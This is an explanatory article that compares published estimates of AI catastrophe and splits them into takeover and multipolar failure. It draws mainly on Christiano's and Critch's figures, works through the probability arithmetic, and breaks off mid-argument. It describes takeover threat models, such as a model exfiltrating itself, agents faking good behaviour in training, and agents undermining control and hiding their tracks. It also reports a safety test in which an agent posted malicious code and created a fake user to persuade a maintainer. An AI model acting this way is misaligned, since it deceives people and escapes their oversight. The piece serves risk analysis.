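# Personal estimates of AI catastrophe, split between takeover and multipolar failure

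## What a split estimate says and how to read its numbers

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to catastrophe. The term began as a joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s and spread in 2023, after AI researchers signed an open letter about the danger. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of giving such estimates, cites 0% from the investor Marc Andreessen, 10 to 20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 95% or more from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. These figures are subjective credences, which measure how confident the speaker is. They are not calculated from past cases, because there are none. A reader can examine the reasoning behind an estimate and whether it fits the speaker's other beliefs, but cannot check it against records, as one can with a mortality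 table.

A listener also cannot tell from a total alone what the speaker fears. Suppose two people both answer 40%. One expects an AI system to escape its developers and kill everyone. The other thinks that unlikely, but worries that companies and governments will hand over decisions to machines until people have no say in anything. These two would fund different research and vote for different laws. If a laboratory found a reliable way to make its systems obedient, the first person's estimate should fall a lot, while the second person's might hardly change. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard likewise complains that one figure can mean either that everyone is killed or that people slowly lose control, in which case nobody dies and people may even live very well.

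A split estimate is a published estimate that divides the total risk of AI catastrophe among several paths. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, published one in 2023 in which AI takeover accounts for just under half of the risk. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, has put most of the risk on failures of a world with many AI systems. To compare these figures, readers need to know what each path contains, what each author counts as a catastrophe, and whether the percentages can be added.

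### The paths

*AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world against human wishes. In a *single-system takeover*, one system does this alone. For example, a model could copy itself out of a company's data centre, outwit the people sent to shut it down, and within weeks control the networks and factories that any counterattack would need. Many systems may also take over together. For example, thousands of AIs that run ports, banks and police forces could all pick up aims in training that their owners never intended, then stop taking orders during a crisis.

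*Multipolar failure* is catastrophe caused by the interaction of many AI systems, firms and states rather than by any one of them. It is the main form of *structural risk*, which comes from competition, incentives and institutions and can arise without a malfunctioning machine or a malicious person. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, land earns more under solar panels than under crops, and people starve although nobody set out to kill them. A related but milder outcome is *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people, without a coordinated seizure of power.

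One way to tell multipolar failure from takeover is to ask whether the catastrophe would still happen if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. If it would, the failure is structural. The solar-panel story shows why this test is only rough. By the end, the robots have legal rights and outnumber human voters, and they kill violent protesters as pests. Critch and Tsimerman classify the story as unintentional killing, but someone else could fairly call it a takeover by many systems.

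The remaining paths to catastrophe depend on human intentions. *Misuse* is catastrophe caused by people deliberately using AI to do harm. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a group that wants humanity dead rehearses a worldwide attack in an AI-built simulation until the plan no longer fails, then carries it out. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers this kind of risk more fundamental than rogue machines. He thinks the most important factors are the power that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He therefore argues that people who find a rogue AI implausible have been wrong to dismiss the risk as a whole.

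In an *AI-enabled human takeover*, a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize lasting, illegitimate power. For example, a president could replace soldiers and police with machines that obey only him, after which no strike, mutiny or election could remove him. Because the AI works as designed, most authors treat this path separately from AI takeover.

*War* is harder to classify. In the story, two governments program their drone fleets to retaliate against any border violation, and each reprisal triggers another until they are in a general war that neither can stop. Critch and Tsimerman, who wrote the story, count it as intentional killing by states. One could as easily call it structural, since the war results from rivalry and automation and neither government wanted it.

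### One system or many, sudden or gradual

Discussions of AI risk often treat "a single system" and "a sudden event" as the same thing. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, comes close to pairing them in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event typically caused by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would be fatal alone, but together they weaken society so much that a shock that a sturdier society could have absorbed sets off one failure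 after another.

Her accumulative path is slow, but it ends with a crash. That makes it different from gradual disempowerment, where the economy may run splendidly throughout, only without people in charge of it. And speed can vary independently of the number of systems, as four short stories make plain:

| | One system | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A single AI improves itself within days and overpowers every rival. | Several AIs pass human ability in the same few months and divide the world's industries among themselves. |
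| **Gradual** | One AI buys more hardware than its competitors year after year, until no coalition can resist it. | AIs take over management, policing and lawmaking a little at a time, and people find that they cannot take them back. |

All four could count as AI takeover under the definition above. A published figure for "takeover" therefore often includes worlds with many AI systems, and it is a mistake to read it as the probability of one rogue machine. Subtracting takeover from the total doesn't give the probability of multipolar failure either, because the remainder may include misuse, and much of what one author calls multipolar may already be counted in another author's takeover figure.

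### What counts as the catastrophe

Authors also differ on how bad an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe, so three outcomes need separate names. *Extinction* means that no humans are left. *Most people dying* leaves open whether the survivors rebuild. A *permanently bad future with survivors* may involve no mass death, but people live under a dictator or under machines and never regain control of their future.

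*Existential catastrophe* means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The death of most people does not automatically count. A war that killed six billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the remaining two billion were able to recover.

The milder end of the scale causes most of the confusion. In the discussion around *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, one participant points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a moderate but permanent loss of human power in the same class as extinction, whereas "doom" has no settled definition. Barnard's extreme case is a future in which everyone who is born has a very good life. On some ethical views, this could still count as a near-total loss, because humanity fails to fill the universe with the far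 larger number of happy lives it might have created. A person who includes that case will report a much higher number than a person who means death, even if both expect the same future.

"Permanent" is also hard to apply. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post that diagrams his estimates, imagines an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power. If the dictator ruled for a thousand years and the world then recovered, that future would not be good, but it would not be irreversibly bad either. An estimate that sorts all futures into "good" and "irreversibly bad" leaves it out.

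The total probability of an AI catastrophe can be divided by path or by outcome. An AI takeover might kill everyone or might leave people alive without power, and so might a multipolar failure. If an author gives 20% for takeover and 15% for most people dying, adding them to get 35% double-counts any takeover that kills most people. Some works also choose one outcome and divide only that outcome by path. Critch and Tsimerman classify only events in which all or almost all humans are killed. They exclude even extinction through falling birth rates, so they also leave out a bloodless dictatorship, however long it lasts.

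### The arithmetic

A hypothetical forecaster gives AI takeover a 20% chance. If no takeover happens, she gives structural failure a 30% chance. For simplicity, she ignores every other path to catastrophe.

Picture a hundred equally likely futures. Takeover happens in 20 of them, which leaves 80. Structural failure happens in 30% of those 80, or 24. In symbols:

P(structural failure and no takeover) = 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24

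Her total is therefore 20 + 24 = 44%. The *structural share*, the fraction of a person's total that falls on multipolar or structural paths, is 24/44, or about 55%. Adding 20 and 30 would wrongly give a total of 50% and a share of 60%.

The 30% is a *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given that something else has or has not happened. The 24% is a *joint probability*, the chance that two things are both true, here that structural failure occurs and takeover does not. Conditional probabilities with different conditions cannot be added, because they are fractions of different groups of futures. Joint probabilities can be added as long as no future is counted twice.

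Suppose she had instead given both figures outright, 20% for takeover and 30% for structural failure, and treated them as independent. Then both occur in 6 of the hundred futures (0.2 × 0.3). For example, competition might wear away human control before AI systems seize what remains. The total is still 44%, because 20 + 30 counts those 6 futures twice. But structural failure's share of that total now depends on how she classifies the 6. Its share is 55% (24 of 44) if she counts them as takeover, and 68% (30 of 44) if she counts them as structural failure.

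Critch and Tsimerman handle overlap by going through five headings in a fixed order (unintentional killing, then killing by states, by institutions, by individuals and by AI itself) and putting each scenario under the first one that fits. The probabilities can then be added without double counting, but the rule favours earlier headings. If a scenario fits both killing by states and killing by AI itself, it is counted under states, because AI comes last.

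A time horizon can move the share even more. Say the forecaster places all 20 of her takeover points within ten years of the arrival of very powerful AI, but only 4 of her 24 structural points, because she expects economies and institutions to change slowly. The same beliefs then give a total of 24% and a structural share of about 17% (4/24) for those ten years, but 44% and about 55% (24/44) for the century. Estimates with short horizons tend to make slow paths look small, and many published figures don't state a horizon. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) notes that people use "p(doom)" for the chance of death within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after the arrival of human-level AI or superintelligence.

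Those last two readings are conditional on a technology, and such a condition can change the total without changing the share. If the forecaster's 44% assumes that someone builds superintelligence, and she gives that a 50% chance, then her overall figure is 22%, with 10 points for takeover and 12 for structural failure. The structural share is still about 55%. It changes only if one path can happen without superintelligence. If she believes that ordinary AI is enough to hollow out human institutions, she would have to add structural points for the futures in which superintelligence is never built.

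Many authors also leave part of the total, the *residual*, unassigned or put it under "other". If the forecaster said 50% overall but could trace only 44 points to a path, 6 points would be residual and her structural share would be 24/50, or 48%. The share might be as high as 60% if all 6 residual points came from structural failures she had not thought of.

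## Paul Christiano, 2023: takeover is just under half of the risk

Paul Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from data, in 2017. He then joined OpenAI to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and eventually ran its language-model alignment team. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback there, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He had founded the Alignment Research Center and was working there when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast.

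In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano's estimate as 10 to 20%, between 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and more than 90% for Yudkowsky. A month later Christiano set out his odds in full in *My views on "doom"*, where the largest figure is 46%. One reader commented that they had thought his number was closer to 20% than to 50%. The 20% and 46% figures can both be right, because 20% is his estimate for most humans dying, and 46% also covers futures that people survive but cannot repair.

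He wrote the post to clear up this kind of confusion. He explained in the comments that some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. People also often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI. That question has many versions with different answers, so he answered several of them side by side.

### Three lists that overlap

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reprints his figures, which come in three lists.

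The first estimate is a 22% chance of AI takeover. Of this, 15 percentage points cover takeover by AI systems that humans build, including anything that happens before human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7 points cover the possibility that the AI humans build does not take over, but builds even smarter AI, and a takeover follows some day. Human engineers could therefore do their own job well and still lose control, because AI would design the later systems.

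The second list covers the probability that most humans die within ten years of "powerful AI". He defines "most" as more than half, and "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He puts the probability at 20%, with 11 points for deaths through takeover and 9 for other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

In his third and broadest list, Christiano gives a 46% probability to humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. This is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for spoiling the future in some other way while technology is changing very fast. His examples of the last are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

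Adding the three headline figures would count some futures more than once. Sorting a hundred equally likely futures into groups that do not overlap shows how the lists fit together:

| Kind of future | Out of 100 | Takeover list | Mass-death list | Ruined-future list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die within ten years | 11 | 11 | – | 11 |
| …the same futures, counted as deaths | – | – | 11 | – |
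| AI takes over and most people live through those years | 11 | 11 | – | 11 |
| No takeover, but war, terrorism or the like kills most people | 9 | – | 9 | 9 |
| No takeover or mass death, but people ruin the future in another way | 15 | – | – | 15 |
| None of these | 54 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **100** | **22** | **20** | **46** |

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points, or about 48%, and other paths account for the remaining 24. Less than half of his "doom" is mass death: in 26 of the 46 bad futures, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. The other 54 futures are not all good, as the objection about a very long-lived dictator showed.

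The takeover list has no deadline, while the other two cover ten years, so one reader asked whether the 7% for later AI also fell within the ten. Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability did, and that his views were not precise enough to distinguish that portion from the total. Another reader pointed out that the share of takeovers that kill most people could be higher than 11 out of 22, because some might do so after the ten years. If such late deaths accounted for 3 more points, the share would be 14 out of 22, or 64%. Christiano also called the 9 points "extinction" in one list and the death of most humans in another. He conceded that this was imprecise and said he had assumed that, without a takeover, the two were about equally likely.

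Christiano thought that if most people survived an AI takeover, it would mainly be because AI systems cared a small amount about humans. He thought such concern could plausibly come from several sources, including commonsense morality and values that turn out complicated and messy, but he had not thought deeply about it. Whether the chance of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90% made little difference to his priorities, because he expected a world run by AI that cares little about people to be bad for them even if they survived.

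### What he means by takeover

Christiano's 22% estimate for takeover covers takeover by many AI systems, not only by one. In the interview with Filan, he pictured a huge collective of AI systems that humans can no longer roll back. He gave a fuller definition in a November 2026 lecture, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*. In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. If Donald Trump wanted to stop them, he would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't specify how many systems are involved or how fast the takeover happens.

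In a March 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, Christiano had argued that failure would probably not match the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He told a different story in two parts.

In the first part, which he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Much of what people want is hard to measure, so they train systems on measurable stand-ins. Suppose a police force trains a system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system can do that by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. If companies, schools and ministries all do something similar, their figures can keep improving while what the figures were meant to track gets worse. Christiano called the result a slow-rolling catastrophe.

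The second part, "going out with a bang", is about what training can produce by accident. Training keeps whatever scores well, and Christiano compared it to a competitive economy or a natural ecosystem, where "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence tend to spread. A system with such a pattern might behave well for years, because good behaviour earns it more responsibility. Eventually these patterns can dominate what the system does, and then it breaks down suddenly. If that happened in banks, power grids and armies within the same few weeks, people would lose control to many systems at once, although no single mastermind had planned it.

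The second part clearly counts as takeover, but the first is harder to place. If the measured targets end up steering society while people only watch, AI systems are arguably in control, and the case belongs in the 22%. If people can still change course but have built a world that serves nobody, it fits better among the 15 points for other ways of ruining the future. The 2023 lists don't specify which applies, so they don't show how much probability Christiano gave to a slow loss of influence. Re-sorting his figures under another author's definitions can therefore change the structural share a good deal.

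Christiano never estimates the probability of takeover by a single system. It can be at most 22%, his estimate for all AI takeover, and his 2019 view suggests he would put it well below that.

Christiano thinks having many systems may even make matters worse. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. He presented this as one of several aggravating factors, and said that removing almost any one of them would still leave some risk.

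### How much weight the numbers bear

Christiano called the figures best guesses and said he had no calibrated model behind them. Only one, the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build, had much to do with his day job. He did not recommend that readers defer to him even on that figure, and "definitely" not on the others, which he had only thought about a bit in passing. This matters for the split because those other figures make up 31 of the 46 points, including everything outside takeover.

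He also asked readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", a joke about how coarse they are. Even one significant figure would round 22% to 20% and 46% to 50%. His answers changed from day to day, usually without new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. One commenter suggested that he report the average or usual range of these answers instead of his answer on the day of writing.

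Christiano's estimates are too rough for the difference between 22% and 24% to show that he considers takeover the smaller danger. He thinks takeover and everything else are about equally likely to cause catastrophe, and he holds even that view loosely.

The figures also assume that people will try to prevent disaster. Christiano estimated the risk without such efforts in reply to a commenter who put the chance of things going badly at 95% or more if AI governance failed. He first gave a 50% chance of takeover, compared with his 22%. He then corrected himself, saying the 50% was for AI systems that humans build and should be compared with 15%. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

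On these numbers, realistic efforts remove more than two-thirds of the risk from human-built AI. But Christiano had limited trust in the comparison because he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent world. Firms have commercial reasons to make products that behave, and he thought those reasons, plus modest concern among staff, might be enough to solve the problem. The commenter had instead used failed governance to mean that people take measures but the measures prove insufficient. A very high probability of disaster is much easier to defend under that definition because it already assumes that the protection did not work.

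A real disagreement remained after they sorted this out. Christiano said he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and he had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. He did not know whether AI systems would learn to fake good behaviour in training, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI would do for people before it could take over. He said someone confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures. That would raise takeover to 44% and, if the other 24 points stayed the same, its share of the total from 48% to about 65%.

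### "Going crazy", and whether the rest is "from AI"

One reader found it interesting that Christiano rated the risk of people "going crazy" after getting AI as roughly comparable to the risk of takeover. That slightly overstates his estimate, because the 15 points he gave to other ways of ruining the future also cover dystopia and unwise commitments, and he did not say how much belongs to each. Still, the 15 points together equal his figure for takeover by human-built AI, the problem he had spent his career on.

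He said very little about what these paths involve. Collective madness might mean that persuasive AI systems confirm everyone's existing beliefs until no two groups can agree on basic facts. An unwise commitment might be a law that a government makes machines enforce forever, so that later generations cannot repeal it even if they see it was a mistake. These examples are not from his post, and without more detail it is hard to judge whether 15 points is too many or too few.

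The surprised reader thought a little effort might achieve a lot if anyone found a workable approach, because far fewer people work on this danger than on takeover. One reason for doubt, raised in a follow-up comment, is that these failures would come later, when the world already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labour, and people today probably have less influence over them than over takeover. Both points seem right, but they bear more on where to spend effort than on how likely the failures are. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted the likelihood itself in a reply with his own figures.

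Another reader wanted a short name for the 46%, but "AI risk" seemed wrong because, on Christiano's own view, most of it was not "from AI". The wording of his lists supports this. He describes the 9 points as deaths that follow either directly from building AI or from a period of rapid change shortly afterwards, and the 15 points as mistakes made during accelerated technological change. In many of these futures, AI speeds everything up and people do the damage. For example, AI could compress fifty years of weapons research into five, and two states could then destroy each other with the results. No AI system would have chosen to kill anyone, but without AI the war would not have happened at that time or with those weapons.

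Whether that war counts as an AI catastrophe depends on the definition, which changes the total even though Christiano's forecasts stay the same. If the definition covers only harm that AI systems themselves cause, the total is little more than the 22% from his lists, and nearly all of it is takeover. If it covers any disaster that would not have happened without AI, the total is closer to 46% and takeover is about half.

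### His figures in 2026

Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He again called the numbers subjective.

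He gave two reasons for thinking the danger is acute. First, AI may soon do all of AI research, and each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers to make further improvements. He thought the field could make more progress in algorithms in the six months after full automation than in nearly a decade before it. Second, developers train their agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead those agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. This second reason resembles the second part of his 2019 story, and by 2026 he had an incident to cite. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he told an audience about a UK government safety test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then created a fake user to help persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

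That audience was at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Field reports that Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him as saying that the three-year risk would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built as fast as they could. He expected them to go slower, but thought the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. A few days later, in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the one-year risk at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that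 he cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

These are the takeover estimates he has given since 2023, with the conditions attached to each:

| Date | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | People try to prevent it | 15% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | Nobody tries to prevent it | 50% |
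| September 2026 | Loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | Takeover within three years | Companies build as fast as they can | About 50% |
| November 2026 | Takeover within one year | Current expectations | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Christiano's view may have changed even though both figures are 15%, because the 2023 estimate had no calendar date and the 2026 estimate covers only the years to 2029. His near-term figures could be high because he now expects powerful AI much sooner, even if his view of how hard it is to control has not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

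The rise from 4% in September to about 10% in November is also less certain than it looks. "More like 10% than 1%" gives only a rough size, and someone who still believed 4% could say it, since 10% is 2.5 times 4% while 4% is four times 1%. His tone had certainly sharpened, but the two statements don't show how much his estimate rose.

As of early December 2026, Christiano has not published a revised split. His new numbers cover only loss of control to AI, not war, permanent dystopia or collective madness. He said in Toronto that many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, but he gave no percentage. His 2026 takeover risk can't be added to the 24 points from 2023 to get a new total, because the first is measured from a calendar date and the second from the arrival of powerful AI.

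## Andrew Critch, 2023 and 2024: most of the risk is multipolar

Andrew Critch puts well over half of his total outside takeover, a larger share than Christiano's 24 of 46 points. Christiano said little about how those disasters would unfold, but Critch described the mechanism in detail two years before he published full odds. Critch took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, worked as an algorithmic stock trader and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before joining Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He began working on the control of AI in 2012, and a few years later decided that dangers involving many systems would attract even less attention than dangers involving one, because researchers find them harder to turn into concrete problems.

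### An economy that no longer needs people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine causing it. In the main one, which he calls the Production Web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Software firms use it to build management assistants, which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly and even settle conflicts. Companies that don't adopt the software fall behind their competitors, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

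Automated companies make deals faster than people can, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without buying from anyone else. One of them develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

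At first, goods are plentiful and very cheap, so the public has little to complain about, and courts that judge monopolies by their effect on consumers find no harm. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then have less and less reason to please humans. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out.

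The story depends on a group of industries that can sustain one another. In 2024 Critch listed them as mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. He calls this group the *machine economy*. Mines and refineries supply metal, factories turn it into robots and more mining equipment, builders put up the factories, power companies run them, and freight firms move everything around. No step needs a human worker or customer. The *human economy* consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education, entertainment and care of the environment. A machine economy could keep growing even if all of these withered. Critch uses *industrial dehumanization* to mean the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy that no longer needs or serves humans.

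He thinks the order of events hardly matters, and all four versions of his story end the same way. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the business and boom until the stricter ones give in. The fourth is much faster, taking little more than a year. Trading programs make enough money to build free houses, and they give homeowners cars and yachts so that nobody presses for regulation.

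Critch calls a process like this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it carries on when someone interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who performs which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan. In the Production Web, competition to produce more keeps the process going, because a company that stops automating loses its customers to rivals.

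War can work the same way, much as in the later story of the drone fleets. In the 2021 version, a faulty attack-warning system sets off all-out retaliation that kills everyone. Putting human officers in charge of the launch doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and see the same false alarm. The underlying process is deterrence, in which each side answers a threat with a threat. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept and commented as tkgilbert, recommended explaining such failures more by the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, than by the choices of particular firms.

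Critch thinks that making each AI system safe, which is the more usual approach, and reducing competitive pressure are both valuable and arguably necessary. One reviewer who admired the post doubted that competition is as relentless as the stories require, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt against automation. This is a fair criticism of how fast the stories unfold. It applies less to a version that takes decades, since a firm can resist a cheaper rival for years and still eventually lose.

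### Christiano's objection

Christiano objected in the comments that the companies in the story don't serve their own shareholders. A firm that did could automate fully, trade at top speed and invest nearly everything it earned, and its owners could still spend the proceeds on what they wanted, including food and clean air. He asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. He also argued that if machines can secure electricity for their factories, machines loyal to people should work as hard to secure water. He therefore saw the story mainly as a failure to align individual systems, the problem he works on.

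Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, he suggested, the board meets the automated chief executive regularly to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without consulting it. The system may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes all the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may even hinder one. Critch saw this as a bargaining failure in which each system does roughly what its owner asks and the combined result is a disaster.

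Christiano was not persuaded. He considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. He and Critch were classifying the same hypothetical company differently.

They also disagreed about how much a firm loses by caring about people, which Christiano thought was very little. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and one investor saves 95%, that investor's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. The loss is closer to a third if wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, which strengthens his point. Keeping humans alive would take a tiny part of such an economy, so competition alone would take an extremely long time to squeeze them out.

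Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he thought the early years could be decisive. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction that cares only about efficient production grows slowly enough that the leaders don't intervene. It makes its country more productive, and the other country lets a similar faction grow to keep up. The two factions then cooperate better with each other than the original cultures do, because their goals are simpler.

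Christiano asked why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But ordinary self-interest would explain such a deal, and the example doesn't show why the result would be bad for people. Christiano had the stronger argument on this point. Critch's account of the boards that cannot slow down is more convincing, because it requires only that rivals distrust one another, not that factions form an alliance.

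Another commenter expected governments to solve the boards' problem, because a few powers control a large part of the world economy, have armies that can coerce any company, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers honestly told them that unregulated competition would kill everyone, including themselves, they would have good reason to stop it. Critch replied that he gave at least a 10% chance to a race to the bottom between two or more cultures that ends in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance to a single power taking over the world. He phrased these as prices at which he would buy and sell bets, so his real estimate for the race to the bottom may have been well above 10%. Even the stated odds make the multipolar path at least three times as likely as a takeover by a single power.

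One commenter said that the Production Web requires failures of both coordination and alignment, and becomes implausible if either is avoided. Critch counts it as multipolar because competition drives it. Christiano could count much of it within his 22% for takeover, since the systems end up pursuing goals their owners never chose. Some of the difference between Critch's later split and Christiano's therefore comes from how they classify outcomes, and they might expect rather similar events.

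### The May 2023 split

Critch gave his first full set of odds in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He thought humanity had about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years and about an 80% chance of going extinct. He gave 15 to 25% to extinction caused by an out-of-control *singleton*, a single AI system with decisive power. He gave about 50% to extinction caused by the combined effects of many AI systems. This would happen some years after developers had built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and had made each system "safe", meaning that it obeys its creators and users. He referred readers to his 2021 stories for why obedience would not be enough.

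His singleton estimate had been 10 to 15% until shortly before. He raised it by 5 to 10 points after watching Microsoft, which he accused of deploying AI models recklessly. He wanted regulators to ban the company from training large models. He therefore did not treat the risk from a single system as purely technical, since the chance that developers lose control depends partly on who they are and how much of a hurry they are in.

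The two paths add up to between 65 and 75%, which leaves 5 to 15 of the 80 points unassigned. Some of these may not be AI risk, because Critch wrote only that AI would *probably* be a crucial part of how humanity is destroyed. If all 80 points are AI risk, the structural share is 50/80, or about 63%. If the unassigned points represent nuclear wars and pandemics that would have happened without AI, the AI total is 65 to 75% and the structural share is between 67 and 77%.

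In the post, Critch also put humanity's chance of survival below 10% if there is no major international effort to regulate AI. So out of a hundred futures, humanity survives without such an effort in fewer than 10. Since he expected humanity to survive in about 20, more than half of those must be futures with serious regulation. He called the chance of adequate regulation small, but it must be at least one in nine for his estimates to be consistent.

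When a reader asked how humanity might avoid this outcome, Critch said he had no success story. His best guess was a worldwide framework governing how much computing power anyone may use and for what. The same reader suggested asking the obedient AGIs to solve the bargaining problem for everyone. This could fail if the AGIs were bad at that kind of problem, which the reader thought was partly philosophical. Christiano's side had made a similar proposal in 2021, and it remains one of the better reasons to think 50% is too high, because if obedient AGIs can run the world economy, some of them can probably draft a treaty.

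### The October 2024 split

In October 2024 Critch published a second split, in an essay about why he had gone to work in healthcare technology. He now gave humanity a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He put 35% on losing control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction, and "an additional 50%" on humans surviving that first danger but gradually handing the Earth over to AGI. On this path, humanity dies out from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict.

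| Outcome, in percentage points | May 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction after loss of control over an early system | 15–25 | 35 |
| Extinction through multipolar effects | About 50 | 50 |
| Extinction with no path given | 5–15 | 0 |
| Survival | About 20 | 15 |
| **Structural share of the total** | **About 63%** | **About 59%** |

The two columns don't match exactly. The 2023 estimate covers 50 years, while in 2024 Critch said he expected the full 85% by 2050. In the first row, the 2023 figure covers a singleton and the 2024 figure covers any of the first few AGI systems. This broader category may account for part of the rise from 15–25% to 35%.

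Critch attached dates to most of his 2024 figures. He thought AGI would arrive before the end of 2029 with 80% probability. He placed 28 of the 35 points for loss of control before 2030, meaning that events by then would make extinction unavoidable, with the last deaths before 2040. He placed 40 of the 50 points for industrial dehumanization between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. In a forecast that covered only the years to 2030, most of the risk would therefore come from takeover.

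The 50% is a joint probability: control does not fail early, and humanity dies out anyway. To see how pessimistic it is, one has to set aside the 35 futures in a hundred where early control fails. That leaves 65, and humanity goes extinct in 50 of them:

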